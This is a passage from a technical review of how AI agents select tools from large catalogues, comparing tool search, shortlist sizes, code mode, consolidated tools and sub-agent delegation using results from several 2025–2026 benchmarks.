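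Both companies had a commercial reason to publish a poor result for Anthropic, and both tests involved Claude models from 2025. The tests show that keyword search can miss common tools in a large catalogue, but they are weak evidence about how agents with the leading models of late 2026 would perform. A stronger model may write better queries and recover from a bad search.

### When the agent runs the search itself

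*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison of agents that search for tools with agents that see them all. It tested seven gateways between agents and MCP servers. Four show the model every tool, and three give it tools for exploring the catalogue. The agents attempted 150 tasks in customer management, finance and travel, first with only the relevant servers connected and then with up to 1,500 unrelated tools added.

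The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed with no extra tools and with 1,500 extra tools. The OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw are two programs for running agents.

| Agent | All tools shown, 0 → 1,500 extra | Agent searches, 0 → 1,500 extra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.3 → 65.3 | 47.5 → 42.0 |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw | 86.7 → 80.7 | 71.8 → 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 in the OpenAI Agents SDK | 87.2 → 83.3 | 85.1 → 85.6 |

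GPT-5.1 did worse when it had to search for tools than when it was given a full list, even though the list included 1,500 irrelevant tools. It completed 23 percent of tasks with a gateway that requires the model to explore the catalogue layer by layer, partly because it skipped steps and called tools that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 completed 87 percent with the same gateway. A model therefore needs to search well to benefit from a shorter list.

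With GPT-5.4, tool search scored about 2 points lower than showing the model every tool when there were no extra tools, and about 2 points higher when there were 1,500. This is closer to a tie than to the crossover Zheng and colleagues describe. They ran each test once, and with 1,500 extra tools, the four gateways that showed GPT-5.4 every tool scored from 78 to 87 percent, so gateways of the same design differed by more than the two designs did. OpenAI found a tie with the same model.

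The extra tools were also easy to ignore because Zheng and colleagues removed any server related to the tasks. A company's catalogue would contain similar tools as well as unrelated ones, so showing the agent every tool would probably do more harm there than in this test. Similar tools would also make searching harder, and the experiment can't show which approach would lose more accuracy.

In GatewayBench the model searched the catalogue itself, so its own ability helped it find the tools it needed. This explains why the results differ from those in DynamicMCPBench, where stronger models lost more from search. There, a separate program chose the tools, and even a stronger model could not correct the program's mistakes.

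Searching used much less context, even without a gain in accuracy. With 1,500 extra tools, GPT-5.4 processed about 233,000 tokens per turn when given every tool and 12,600 when it searched. Searching also cut the average task time from 64 seconds to 39. With no extra tools, searching increased the time from 21 seconds to 30 because it added steps.

Arcade also found little difference in accuracy when it tested newer models. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed list of 100 tools with Arcade's own search over the same 100. The agents did office work across services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

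| Agent | Completed with the full list | Completed with search | Change in input tokens | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna | 273 of 327 | 276 of 327 | −17% | −5.5% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 | −40% | −22% |

Arcade has an interest in a favorable result, but its design was fair in that each agent attempted the same workflows in both conditions, and checks on the records determined whether it had succeeded. Claude Code's built-in tool search was switched off, so this wasn't a test of Anthropic's version. Part of Claude Code's saving also came from keeping long tool results out of the conversation, which Arcade did only in the search condition. Cost fell by a smaller percentage than input tokens did because cached definitions are cheap, and for Codex the saving was small enough to be due to chance.

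The first search found every tool the workflow required in 93 percent of the Codex sessions. On ToolRet, the same company's search found every required tool for 45 percent of requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the catalogue in the office test was far smaller and the agent wrote its own descriptions of what it needed. But they suggest that a search that scores poorly on ToolRet can still work well in a smaller, well-organized catalogue.

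When the first search missed a tool, the agent had usually failed to ask for it. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of the 24 missed calls to the ranking, and most of the rest to how the agent divided up the task. The agent found ten of the missing tools later, when it searched for a step it had left out at first, so an agent limited to one search would not have found them.

Repeated searching can use more tokens and time, however. Compared with having the full list, Codex used 28 percent fewer input tokens when it searched once, but 32 percent more when it searched three times. Zhang tested AnyTool, an older system in which a model works its way through the catalogue, on 345 AppWorld requests that each needed at least two operations. AnyTool found all the needed operations for 30 percent of requests, while methods that used at most one model call and no training on similar requests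 did so for no more than 10 percent. But AnyTool typically needed 31 model calls and about five minutes per request.

AnyTool's failures also show that more searching helps only if the model can identify what is still missing. It usually found the operation named in the request but stopped before finding the ones that supplied its inputs, such as a login or an identifier. COLT, a search program trained on 90 example requests, found everything needed for 33 percent of requests without any model calls, so a company with records of past tasks may be able to train a search program instead of paying for long searches.

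### The wording of queries and descriptions

A search can fail because of the query, the tool's description or both. Having the model write the query, which improved searches in MCP-Zero, doesn't help with every request. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared two ways of searching 46,984 web operations. One used the user's own words. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash first described hypothetical tools for the task and then searched for real ones like them.

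The user's words worked better for requests aimed at a single tool, with a recall at 5 of 37 percent, compared with 29 percent for the imagined tools. The imagined tools did better for requests that needed several tools from the same category, with 19 percent compared with 14 percent. For requests that spanned several categories, the difference in recall was too small to be conclusive.

The model's wording made the search worse when it removed a useful name. A user asked for the latest news about crime in Germany, and the right tool was called "German Police and Crime News Live". The model's wording described a hypothetical, general `news_article_search_api`, and the search no longer found the right tool. But when a user wanted to monitor the status of video uploads, searching with the model's more technical wording found tools that a search with the original request had missed. A host could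 search with both the original request and the model's wording, although the results would then take up more of the shortlist.

Descriptions are easier for a developer to control. Microsoft reports that adding hidden search words to Foundry helped its search find the right tools about 56 percent more often and raised the agent's accuracy by about 55 percent. If these are relative changes, the agent's accuracy with search was about 62 percent of its accuracy with the full catalogue before the words were added, and the added words closed most of that gap.

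A comparison between search and a full catalogue therefore partly tests the catalogue's descriptions. The same search could appear to reduce accuracy substantially at a company that had connected its servers without editing their descriptions, but only slightly after someone had reviewed the failures and revised the descriptions. Microsoft doesn't report whether it chose the extra words using the same requests it later used to measure the improvement. If it did, the improvement would probably be smaller on new requests.

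## How many tools should a search return?

A short list of search results may omit a tool the task needs, while a long one reintroduces the distraction of irrelevant tools. A missing tool usually hurts current models' performance more than a few extra ones do, so a search should generally return slightly too many tools rather than too few.

### What extra tools add and what they cost

The test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose from shortlists of different lengths shows both sides of this trade-off. Repantis and colleagues used BM25 to rank 370 functions for each of 120 requests. When the right tool was on the list, the model chose more accurately from shorter lists. The last column of the table covers all requests, including those for which the right tool was missing from the list.

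| Shortlist | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adjusted to the request, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Returning five tools gave the best overall result, but it beat the adjusted lists by only two requests. The difference was larger for the 23 requests where BM25 had ranked the right tool between second and fifth. The model chose correctly for 61 percent of these with five tools and for about 48 percent with the adjusted lists, which were often too short to include the right tool.

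Longer lists can help more when tasks need several tools, as they did for all four models in the catalogue experiment by Kamiński and colleagues. In a separate test, the same team gave two models the tools they needed and varied the others. Replacing random extra tools with very similar ones lowered one model's accuracy by 3 points and raised the other's by 3 points. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) found that ten extra tools lowered the success rate by half a point, within the margin of error, and added about 5,300 tokens.

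Misleading tools do more harm. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) gave agents about 13 useful tools for each task, then added 40 variants that failed or returned misleading results. GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell from 76 to 48 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 100 to 96 and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 100 to 92.

If a model handles extra tools well, it is therefore safer to start with a shortlist of 10 or 20 tools than with three. At 950 tokens per definition and Fable 5.2's prices, ten more tools cost about 10 cents to write to the cache and a fifth of a cent on each later request.

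### Correcting for chance

A longer list is more likely to contain a useful tool even if the search picks tools at random, so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a better search. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this with a measure they call bits-over-random:

```
bits over random = log2(success rate of the search ÷ success rate of random lists)
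```

A search succeeds if its list contains at least one useful tool. A score of zero bits means the search does no better than chance, and each additional bit means it does twice as well.

To find the random success rate, suppose that R of the N tools in a catalogue are useful and a program draws k tools at random. It can draw C(N, k) different lists, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Of these lists, C(N − R, k) contain only useless tools. The chance of drawing at least one useful tool is therefore:

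```
random success = 1 − C(N − R, k) ÷ C(N, k)
```

Repantis and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's five-server setup, which has 58 tools, and assume that four are useful for a typical task. The chance that five random tools are all useless is (54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50) ÷ (58 × 57 × 56 × 55 × 54), or 69 percent, so a random list succeeds 31 percent of the time. A perfect search always succeeds, which makes it worth log2(1 ÷ 0.31), or 1.7 bits. In the last two columns of the table, a list succeeds only if it contains all four useful tools.

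| Tools returned | Random list has at least one | Value of a perfect search | Random list has all four | Value of a perfect search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits | 0.001% | 16.4 bits |
| 10 | 54% | 0.9 bits | 0.05% | 11.0 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.3 bits | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |

Under the first rule, even a perfect search of 20 tools is hardly better than chance. As a general guide, Repantis and colleagues multiply k by R and divide by N, which gives the average number of useful tools in a random list. When this number reaches 3 to 5, random lists succeed 95 to 99 percent of the time, so the success rate no longer distinguishes a good search from a bad one.

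They tested the idea on documents from online newsgroups, about 5 percent of which counted as relevant to each query. When a BM25 search returned 100 documents instead of 10, its success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent, but its value fell from 1.2 bits to 0.01. The accuracy of a language model that used the documents to answer multiple-choice questions fell from 66 to 50 percent, and with a second search method it fell from 68 to 58 percent. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, and the paper has no comparable test with tools.

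The measure has two limitations when applied to tools. First, the right version of it depends on whether the four useful tools are alternatives or steps in one task. If any of four email tools would do, finding one is enough. If the agent has to look up a customer, find an order, issue a refund and send a message, it needs all four tools, and a perfect search that returns 20 tools is worth 6.5 bits instead of 0.3. Repantis and colleagues describe stricter versions of the measure, but in their tool example they count a search as successful if it finds at least one useful tool.

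Second, the measure doesn't reflect how well the model handles a long list. Loading every tool always scores zero because it narrows nothing down, but the agent may still succeed. In GatewayBench, GPT-5.4 did about as well with full lists as with search.

### Fixed or adaptive length

Repantis and colleagues used this measure to train a small program that produced the shortlists that adjusted to each request. The program goes down the ranked list one tool at a time, using the search scores so far to decide whether to stop. If the shortlist contains the right tool when the program stops, the reward is the value in bits of a perfect search at that length, and otherwise it is zero.

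The table shows how often the right tool was on the list, with the number of tools in brackets. The first row comes from a version of the program that had less incentive to stop early than the version tested with Sonnet.

| Benchmark and search method | Fixed length | Adaptive length |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, BM25 | 90.8% (50) | 90.3% (7.4) |
| Berkeley leaderboard, embeddings | 97.5% (5) | 85.0% (1.4) |
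| ToolBench, embeddings | 64.7% (5) | 61.9% (4.4) |
| MetaTool, BM25 | 83.7% (50) | 96.2% (80.7) |

The adaptive list was clearly better in the first row, where it included almost as many of the right tools as a fixed list seven times as long. BM25 ranked the right tool first for some requests and far down for others, and its scores gave some indication of which requests it had ranked well.

In the second row, the reward led the program to stop too soon. The embedding search ranked the right tool first for 93 of the 120 test requests and in the top five for 117. With a catalogue of 370 tools, the reward for showing the right tool is 8.5 bits if it is shown alone and 6.2 if it is one of five. Always showing one tool would therefore average 6.6 bits per request and always showing five would average 6.1, even though the longer list would include the right tool for 24 more requests. An agent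 that can easily read four more definitions would be better off with five tools, despite the lower reward.

On ToolBench, the adaptive list's gains and losses were more even. When the right tool ranked between 6th and 20th, a fixed list of five always missed it, and the adaptive list found it 17 percent of the time. But the adaptive list also missed a quarter of the right tools ranked second to fifth. It therefore found the right tool for 13 requests that the fixed list missed, but missed it for about 30 that the fixed list got right. In MetaTool, BM25 ranked the right tool first only a third of the time. Because the ranking was such a weak guide, the program showed 81 of the 100 candidates on average.

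*MagicSelector* (2026) sets the length of the list with a rule instead of a trained reward. It ends the list where the tools' relevance to the request drops, or where one tool's description is very different from the next. A large difference between descriptions may mark the end of a group of similar tools, but if a task needs both a flight and a hotel, the hotel tool could come just after that point and be left out.

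Adapting the number of tools returned to each search is most useful when the right tool's rank varies widely, the search scores reflect that variation, and extra tool definitions have serious drawbacks. If the right tool is nearly always in the top five, a fixed list of five is simpler and hard to improve on.

### Tasks that need several tools

If a task needs five tools and a search has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, it will find all five only 59 percent of the time. To find all five 90 percent of the time, it would need a 98 percent chance of finding each one. Researchers therefore also measure completeness at k, the share of requests for which the first k results include every needed tool. *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a trained embedding search whose first three results included, on average, 69 percent of the needed tools (recall at 3) but included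 every needed tool for only 40 percent of requests (completeness at 3).

Zhang compared several ways of improving completeness on AppWorld and on MCP-Bench, a set of 103 tasks with 257 tools from real MCP servers. The typical AppWorld request needed six operations. The table shows completeness when a search returns 16 results.

| Search method | Model calls per request | AppWorld | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
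| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 13% |
| Embeddings | 0 | 2% | 27% |
| Model splits the request into steps | 1 | 4% | 36% |
| Links between tools | 0 | 10% | 24% |
| Model explores the catalogue (AnyTool) | 31–38 | 30% | 40% |
| Trained on sets of tools (COLT) | 0 | 33% | 58% |

Splitting the request before searching raised recall on AppWorld from 19 to 42 percent but hardly improved completeness. About half of the operations this method missed supply an input to another operation, and AnyTool often missed such operations too.

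Returning more tools is an alternative to planning the search first. In the Apple study, Zhang and colleagues found that on requests needing several tools from one category, searching with the user's own words and returning ten tools gave about the same recall as planning the search and returning five. Planning roughly doubled the number of tokens and added a model call before work could begin, while the longer list gave the model twice as many tools to consider. Zhang and colleagues suggest planning only when the best match for the user's words has a low similarity score, but they haven't tested this rule.

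They also found that when the search returned none of the right tools, the model planned to use wrong ones about 70 percent of the time. The researchers didn't execute these plans, but a real agent might have.

#### Links between tools

A dependency graph records which tools supply the inputs that other tools need, so a search that finds one tool can follow the links to the others. Such dependencies are common. Partee and colleagues found that 504 of the 1,181 tools in the toolkits Arcade maintains itself need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

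In Zhang's comparison, links between tools improved on plain embeddings for AppWorld but not for MCP-Bench. None of the MCP-Bench tools declared its output format, so the program could not work out which tools supplied which inputs. A language model proposed 254 links instead, which raised completeness from 19 to 24 percent. Graph search might do better if server developers described their tools' outputs.

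#### Scoring whole sets

Hong and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a flight to Tokyo, a hotel, a weather forecast and a currency conversion. An ordinary search scores each tool separately and puts three flight tools in the top four, leaving no room for weather or currency. Their system, HYSET, scores combinations of tools:

```
score of a set = how well the set fits the request
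                 + for each pair of tools in the set,
                   how well the pair works together in a set of that size
```

The size of a tool set matters because tools combine differently in small and large tasks. In ToolBench, weather and currency tools appear together in 0.4 percent of two-tool sets and 23 percent of four-tool sets. Scoring every possible set would take too long, so HYSET first narrows the catalogue to 20 tools and then scores all 21,699 sets of one to five tools from those 20. This takes about 12 milliseconds per request.

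On ToolBench, the basic version of HYSET scored 78 percent on completeness at 5, compared with 70 percent for the best earlier method. The agent completed 70 percent of tasks with HYSET's sets and 64 percent with the strongest rival's. Part of that lead came from training on whether the agent had succeeded, and a rival given the same training reached 67 percent. HYSET also chooses how many tools to return. Its sets were about half the size of a top-five list, and the agent did slightly better with them than when HYSET had to return five tools. The agent's model had 7 billion parameters and may have benefited more from short lists than a leading model would.

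Hong and colleagues drew their training data from a collection of about 200,000 requests with known tool sets. Few companies have a collection like that. Zhang trained a simplified version of HYSET on the same AppWorld requests as COLT, and the simplified version found no complete sets. It wasn't trained on the agent's results and had to handle sets of up to 13 tools, so the test is weak evidence about the full system.

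COLT would have found more of the right tools with a longer list. Of the tools it missed in the top 16, it ranked 58 percent on AppWorld and 90 percent on MCP-Bench between 17th and 50th. Both full catalogues take up only about 60,000 tokens, so a developer with a catalogue of similar size could reasonably return 50 tools or load everything.

### Searching again during a task

An agent that can search repeatedly doesn't need a complete list of tools at the start. Arcade's system returns five tools for each step the agent describes, so an agent that describes three steps can receive up to 15. The length of the list therefore depends on the task, and no separate program is needed to set it.

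Partee and colleagues found that searching for tools increased input tokens by 22 percent on short lookups in catalogues of 8 to 37 tools. They estimate that a fixed list uses fewer tokens when it has fewer than about 25 to 28 tools, or when the agent searches more than 0.63 times per tool call. Arcade's users averaged 0.12 searches per tool call.

Letting an agent expand its tool list can also improve accuracy. In *TaReD* (2026), an agent completed 52 percent of AppWorld tasks when given short descriptions of all 457 tools, and 59 percent when it started with a subset and could look up missing tools. It completed 69 percent with the paper's own method, which organizes tools into a hierarchy of capabilities.

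Repeated search is most useful for long chains of calls. PlanBench-XL, a benchmark of retail tasks, includes a question about when a refund was completed. To answer it, the agent has to go from a shipment number to an order, a return request, an internal review and finally the refund. The middle steps have little in common with the wording of the question. Mazhar and colleagues combined the benchmark's tools with others to make a catalogue of 1,897 tools. When three models had only the top 50 tools from one search, they solved none of the tasks. With the top 500, they solved 19 to 31 percent. With repeated searches that each returned 50 tools, using a version of MCP-Zero, they solved 19 to 37 percent.

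A repeated search should also return new tools. In BRIA, a system Mazhar and colleagues built, an agent that repeats a query gets the next-best tools instead of the same ones. Without this feature, GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell from 23 to 16 percent, a difference of five tasks out of 75.

### Trying tools before choosing one

Sometimes the descriptions don't show which tool or data source is right. A user might ask about a video game purchase without saying which of two databases contains it. An agent that tries one database at a time may stop at the first plausible record, and its failed attempts stay in the context window.

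BRIA tries the candidates separately. The host starts one branch for each database, and each branch runs its own searches and calls without seeing the others. The main agent then compares the results and keeps the useful ones. In this example, it would keep the branch that found the purchase and leave the other branch's history out of its context.

The table compares the MCP-Zero version with BRIA on 75 tasks from each benchmark. PlanBench-XL scores are success rates, and MCP-Atlas scores measure how much of the expected answer the agent gave.

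| Model | PlanBench-XL, MCP-Zero → BRIA | MCP-Atlas, MCP-Zero → BRIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 → 23 | 60 → 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37 → 37 | 75 → 90 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 32 → 39 | 79 → 82 |

Most of these gains are small for a test of only 75 tasks, but BRIA also used less than half as many input tokens on PlanBench-XL. The two systems also search differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the branches. A test without searching comes closer to isolating it. Given the list of useful and misleading tools described earlier, GPT-6 Luna solved 48 percent of tasks as an ordinary agent and 88 percent with BRIA.

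Agents opened branches in about a quarter of PlanBench-XL tasks and a third of MCP-Atlas tasks. Branching helped most when only some of the candidates were relevant, and less when the task needed results from all of them. Mazhar and colleagues let branches use only tools that read information, because an agent that tried three ways of placing an order might place it three times. They suggest that a sandbox, or a way to undo discarded branches, could extend the method to tools that change something.

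## Can an agent avoid choosing tools one at a time?

Whether a model sees the whole catalogue or a shortlist, it normally picks one tool, reads the result and picks the next. An agent can skip many of these steps by writing a program that calls the tools, by using fewer and broader tools, or by delegating parts of the job to other agents. The evidence is strongest for writing programs, especially for tasks with many calls or large results. Delegation has helped some models and hurt others.

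### Code mode

In code mode, the model writes a program that calls tools. The host runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and only the program's printed output enters the context window. Anthropic calls its version programmatic tool calling. In its example, a manager asks which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. The agent has one tool that lists the team, one that returns a person's expenses and one that returns the spending limit for a job level.

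With ordinary calls, the model requests the expenses of all 20 people and gets back 50 to 100 lines for each, covering flights, hotels and meals. More than 2,000 lines end up in its context window, and it has to add them up itself. In code mode, it writes something like this instead:

```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
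    lines = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over)
```

For 20 people, this program makes 41 calls. It pauses at each call while the host runs the tool, and the result goes to the program instead of the model. The model reads only the final output, which is two or three names with their amounts. Python also does the sums, so the model can't make arithmetic mistakes.

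*Codemode*, a documentation page from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives another reason to expect good results. Models have learned from millions of lines of real code, while most of the tool calls they have learned from are artificial examples.

The effects Anthropic measured are smaller than the budget example suggests. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297, probably because the model still has to read much of what it finds. Accuracy rose from 25.6 to 28.5 percent on an internal test of knowledge retrieval and from 46.5 to 51.2 percent on a second set of benchmarks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, so some of these gains could be due to chance. *编程式工具调用*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation on the feature, reports a newer result. On two web research benchmarks, adding code mode to basic search tools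 improved performance by 11 percent on average and used 24 percent fewer input tokens.

#### Which models can do it

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with ordinary tool calls on 309 questions from the Berkeley leaderboard. Code did at least as well for 11 of the 14 models. With code, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72 to 83 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained less than two points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed an actual line break, which crashed any program longer than one line.

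Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many calls. In chains of 12 or more calls, where each call depends on the one before, it scored 19 points higher on average. Claude Sonnet 5 could make up to 70 independent calls at once without code. When a task needed 100, it always left some out unless it wrote a program, which made them all. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with or without code.

The tools in these tests only returned their own inputs, so the scores measure whether a model can write correct calls, not whether its programs can handle real results.

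#### The test with 2,000 tools

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used simulated tools that return data and change records, such as invoices, logs and support tickets. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model. Its catalogue had 42 tools, to which Rai then added unrelated real ones.

| Tools in the catalogue | Ordinary calls: solved | Ordinary calls: tokens per task | Code mode: solved | Code mode: tokens per task |
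|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 90% | 16,000 | 100% | 4,100 |
| 200 | 80% | 148,000 | 100% | 7,800 |
| 2,000 | 0% | did not fit | 90% | 11,900 |

This test had only ten tasks, with one generated version of each (one random seed), so the gaps at 42 and 200 tools are differences of only one and two tasks, respectively. The score at 2,000 tools was zero because the tool definitions overflowed the context window. In an earlier run, the definitions of 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens. At that rate, 2,000 tools would need about 470,000 tokens, which would fit into the million-token windows of the largest current models.

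The code-mode agent also had the advantage of tool search. It started with two tools, one to search the catalogue and one to run programs, while the agent making ordinary calls had every definition loaded. The result at 2,000 tools is therefore at least as much evidence for tool search as for code mode. When Patel and colleagues removed this advantage by loading 128 definitions for both kinds of agent, code averaged 78 percent across the 14 models and ordinary calls averaged 81 percent, though on only 31 questions.

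A larger part of Rai's study separates the two effects better because a small model first chose the same short list of tools for both kinds of agent. This part used the 42-tool catalogue, 119 tasks and three open models. Agents that used programs beat those that made ordinary calls by 16 percentage points for Qwen, 7 for Gemma and 11 for Nemotron. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and once Rai allowed for that, only Qwen's advantage was statistically clear on a score that combined success, tokens and time.

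#### Describing what a tool returns

The model has to write a program that handles a tool's result before it has seen one. If the budget program looks for a field called `amount` and the tool's result names it `total`, the program crashes. Rai had therefore given each tool a handwritten note on the format of its results. Rai then repeated the 119 tasks without these notes. In this comparison, the agent in code mode searched for its own tools.

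| Model | Ordinary calls | Code mode with notes | Code mode without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse in code mode than with ordinary calls. Qwen hardly needed them, possibly because it was better at fixing a program after an error. Separate studies by Zhang and by Wang and colleagues found that real catalogues often lack the information these notes contain. Turning on code mode for a weaker model without the notes could easily make the agent worse. Rai wrote the notes by hand and refined them on similar tasks, so automatically generated ones might help less.

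#### Acting before anyone looks

An agent that writes a program also commits to a plan before seeing any data. The budget program adds up every expense line. If `get_expenses` also returned office supplies, the program would count them as travel, and the model would never see the lines that revealed the mistake.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind in tests of GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1 on MCP-Bench. Agents that called tools one at a time often needed dozens of turns, while those that wrote programs usually needed one. Quality was similar on tasks that used one or two servers, but on some tasks with three, the programs did worse because they left out a condition, such as what to do if a lookup found nothing. An agent that reads each result can see that the lookup failed and try something else.

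Such a mistake is more serious when the program changes something. If the budget program also emailed everyone over the limit, it could send a dozen false warnings before the model or the user had read one. With direct calls, the user could stop the agent after the first email. OpenAI therefore advises developers to use direct calls by default for actions that write data or need approval, and whenever each result should affect the model's next decision. Anthropic recommends code mode for operations that are safe to repeat.

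Developers can restore some of this control inside the program. Cloudflare intercepts each call before it runs, so it can log the call, hold it for approval or later undo its effects. Requiring approval for every email would prevent the false warnings but cause a dozen interruptions. Undoing works for a changed record but not for an email that someone has already read.

### Fewer, broader tools

A developer can also reduce the number of choices by combining several tools into one. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of an agent that books meetings with `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event`. A single `schedule_event` tool could find a free time and make the booking. The model then makes one choice instead of three, and the lists of users and events never enter its context window. Similarly, one `get_customer_context` tool could replace separate tools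 for a customer's profile, transactions and notes.

This takes more work than exposing an existing API, and few developers seem to do it. Mastouri and colleagues found that 92 percent of servers built on a vendor's API simply wrap its operations. Their generator removed some operations and grouped others, which cut the median number of tools per API by a third.

In November 2025, GitHub published a comparison of its Copilot assistant before and after shortening its tool list. Copilot had about 40 built-in tools in the code editor VS Code, not counting any from MCP servers. GitHub used usage and performance data to pick 13 core tools, mainly for reading, searching and editing files and running terminal commands. In tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, success on coding benchmarks was 2 to 5 percentage points higher with the short list. With the full list, the agent tended to ignore explicit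 instructions, misuse tools and make unnecessary calls. In live use, complete responses arrived 400 milliseconds sooner on average with the short list.

The gain is modest, but it shows that even 40 tools from a single developer can hurt a model's performance. GitHub doesn't say how many tasks it used or which of the removed tools caused the problem.

GitHub kept the other tools available in four groups, such as notebook tools and testing tools, which the model can open when it needs them. But the model then has to guess which group to open. When asked to fix a bug and merge the fix, Copilot often opened the search tools, the documentation tools and the local Git tools before it found the merge tool in the group for GitHub's MCP server. GitHub therefore added an embedding search that opens likely groups in advance. In its benchmarks, the tool the model needed was already visible 94.5 percent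 of the time with this search, compared with 69 percent with the fixed default list.

Switching to a few general tools can also make an agent perform worse. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the company replaced four specialized tools in its code reviewer with three general ones for finding, searching and viewing files. Reviews became more expensive and caught fewer problems. The instructions that came with the new tools suited an assistant exploring a whole project, so the reviewer read far more code than it needed. After GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the reviewer started from the proposed change, reviews cost about 20 percent less than with the old tools, at the same quality. Similar instructions did not help Copilot's command-line assistant as much, because its tasks are more open-ended.

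The drawback of a broad tool is that it can do more than the agent needs. A terminal can replace dozens of narrow tools, which is probably one reason 13 tools were enough for Copilot, but an agent that can list files with it can also delete them. A host that grants permission by tool name can allow `list_files` and block `delete_file`, but it has to allow or block the terminal as a whole unless it inspects each command. Even a read-only tool can reveal too much. An agent that called `get_customer_context` for a customer's address would also get the payment history and staff notes.

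### Sub-agents with their own tools

With delegation, a main agent gives parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own instructions, tools and context window. For example, ten sub-agents with 20 tools each could replace a single agent's set of 200. At 950 tokens per definition, each sub-agent would hold about 19,000 tokens of definitions, compared with 190,000 for the single agent. The main agent would choose among ten sub-agent descriptions, and a wrong choice would make the right tool unavailable, as happens when a search picks the wrong server.

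In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether delegation helps on 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and presenting the results. They judged in advance that 89 of the tasks would benefit from sub-agents and 77 would not. Eight models attempted every task twice, once alone and once with the option of delegating to specialist sub-agents. Four kinds of specialist could only look things up, for example in financial data or academic papers, and two could write documents or update other services. The table shows how the option to delegate changed the results.

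| Model | Change in success rate (points) | Tasks gained / lost | Delegated when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +10.2 | 26 / 9 | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +10.2 | 20 / 3 | 60% |
| GLM-5.3 | +4.2 | 16 / 9 | 65% |
| MiniMax M3 | +3.6 | 26 / 20 | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +1.2 | 7 / 5 | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0 | 11 / 11 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −4.2 | 15 / 22 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −21.7 | 9 / 45 | 94% |

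For five of the eight models, the net change was seven tasks or fewer, which could easily be chance. The gains for Kimi and Qwen and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol are too large to dismiss as chance. Ding and colleagues conclude that delegation suits most open models and that closed models do better alone, but they tested only two closed models. They also ran every model in a program based on Kimi Code, made by Kimi's developer. Each model used its provider's default reasoning level ("medium" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "max" for Kimi K3). The two closed models might delegate better in their own developers' programs.

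Some of the gains did not come from delegation. In half of the 26 tasks that Kimi gained, and in 24 of the 26 that MiniMax gained, the main agent could have delegated but did all the work itself. The extra instructions may have led it to a better approach, or the second attempt may have gone better by chance.

When sub-agents helped, it was mostly by working in parallel or by keeping long results and error messages out of the main agent's context. One task was to collect information about many courses, then produce a spreadsheet, a slide presentation and an online sheet. GLM-5.3 sent several sub-agents to read the course pages at the same time and three more to produce the files. It finished in 23 steps, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group, compared with 36 when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol ran four sub-agents one after another on the same task and needed 63 steps,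 compared with 25 alone.

Delegating to sub-agents is expensive even when it is done well. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a plan they had written, which stated when to delegate and to whom. On the tasks it delegated, the model succeeded about as often as it had alone. When it succeeded, it took about 13 percent fewer steps but cost roughly three times as much, partly because each sub-agent has to process its own context. When models made these decisions themselves, the average cost per task fell by 40 cents for Kimi K3 and rose for the others, by between 10 cents for GLM-5.3 Flash and $4.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

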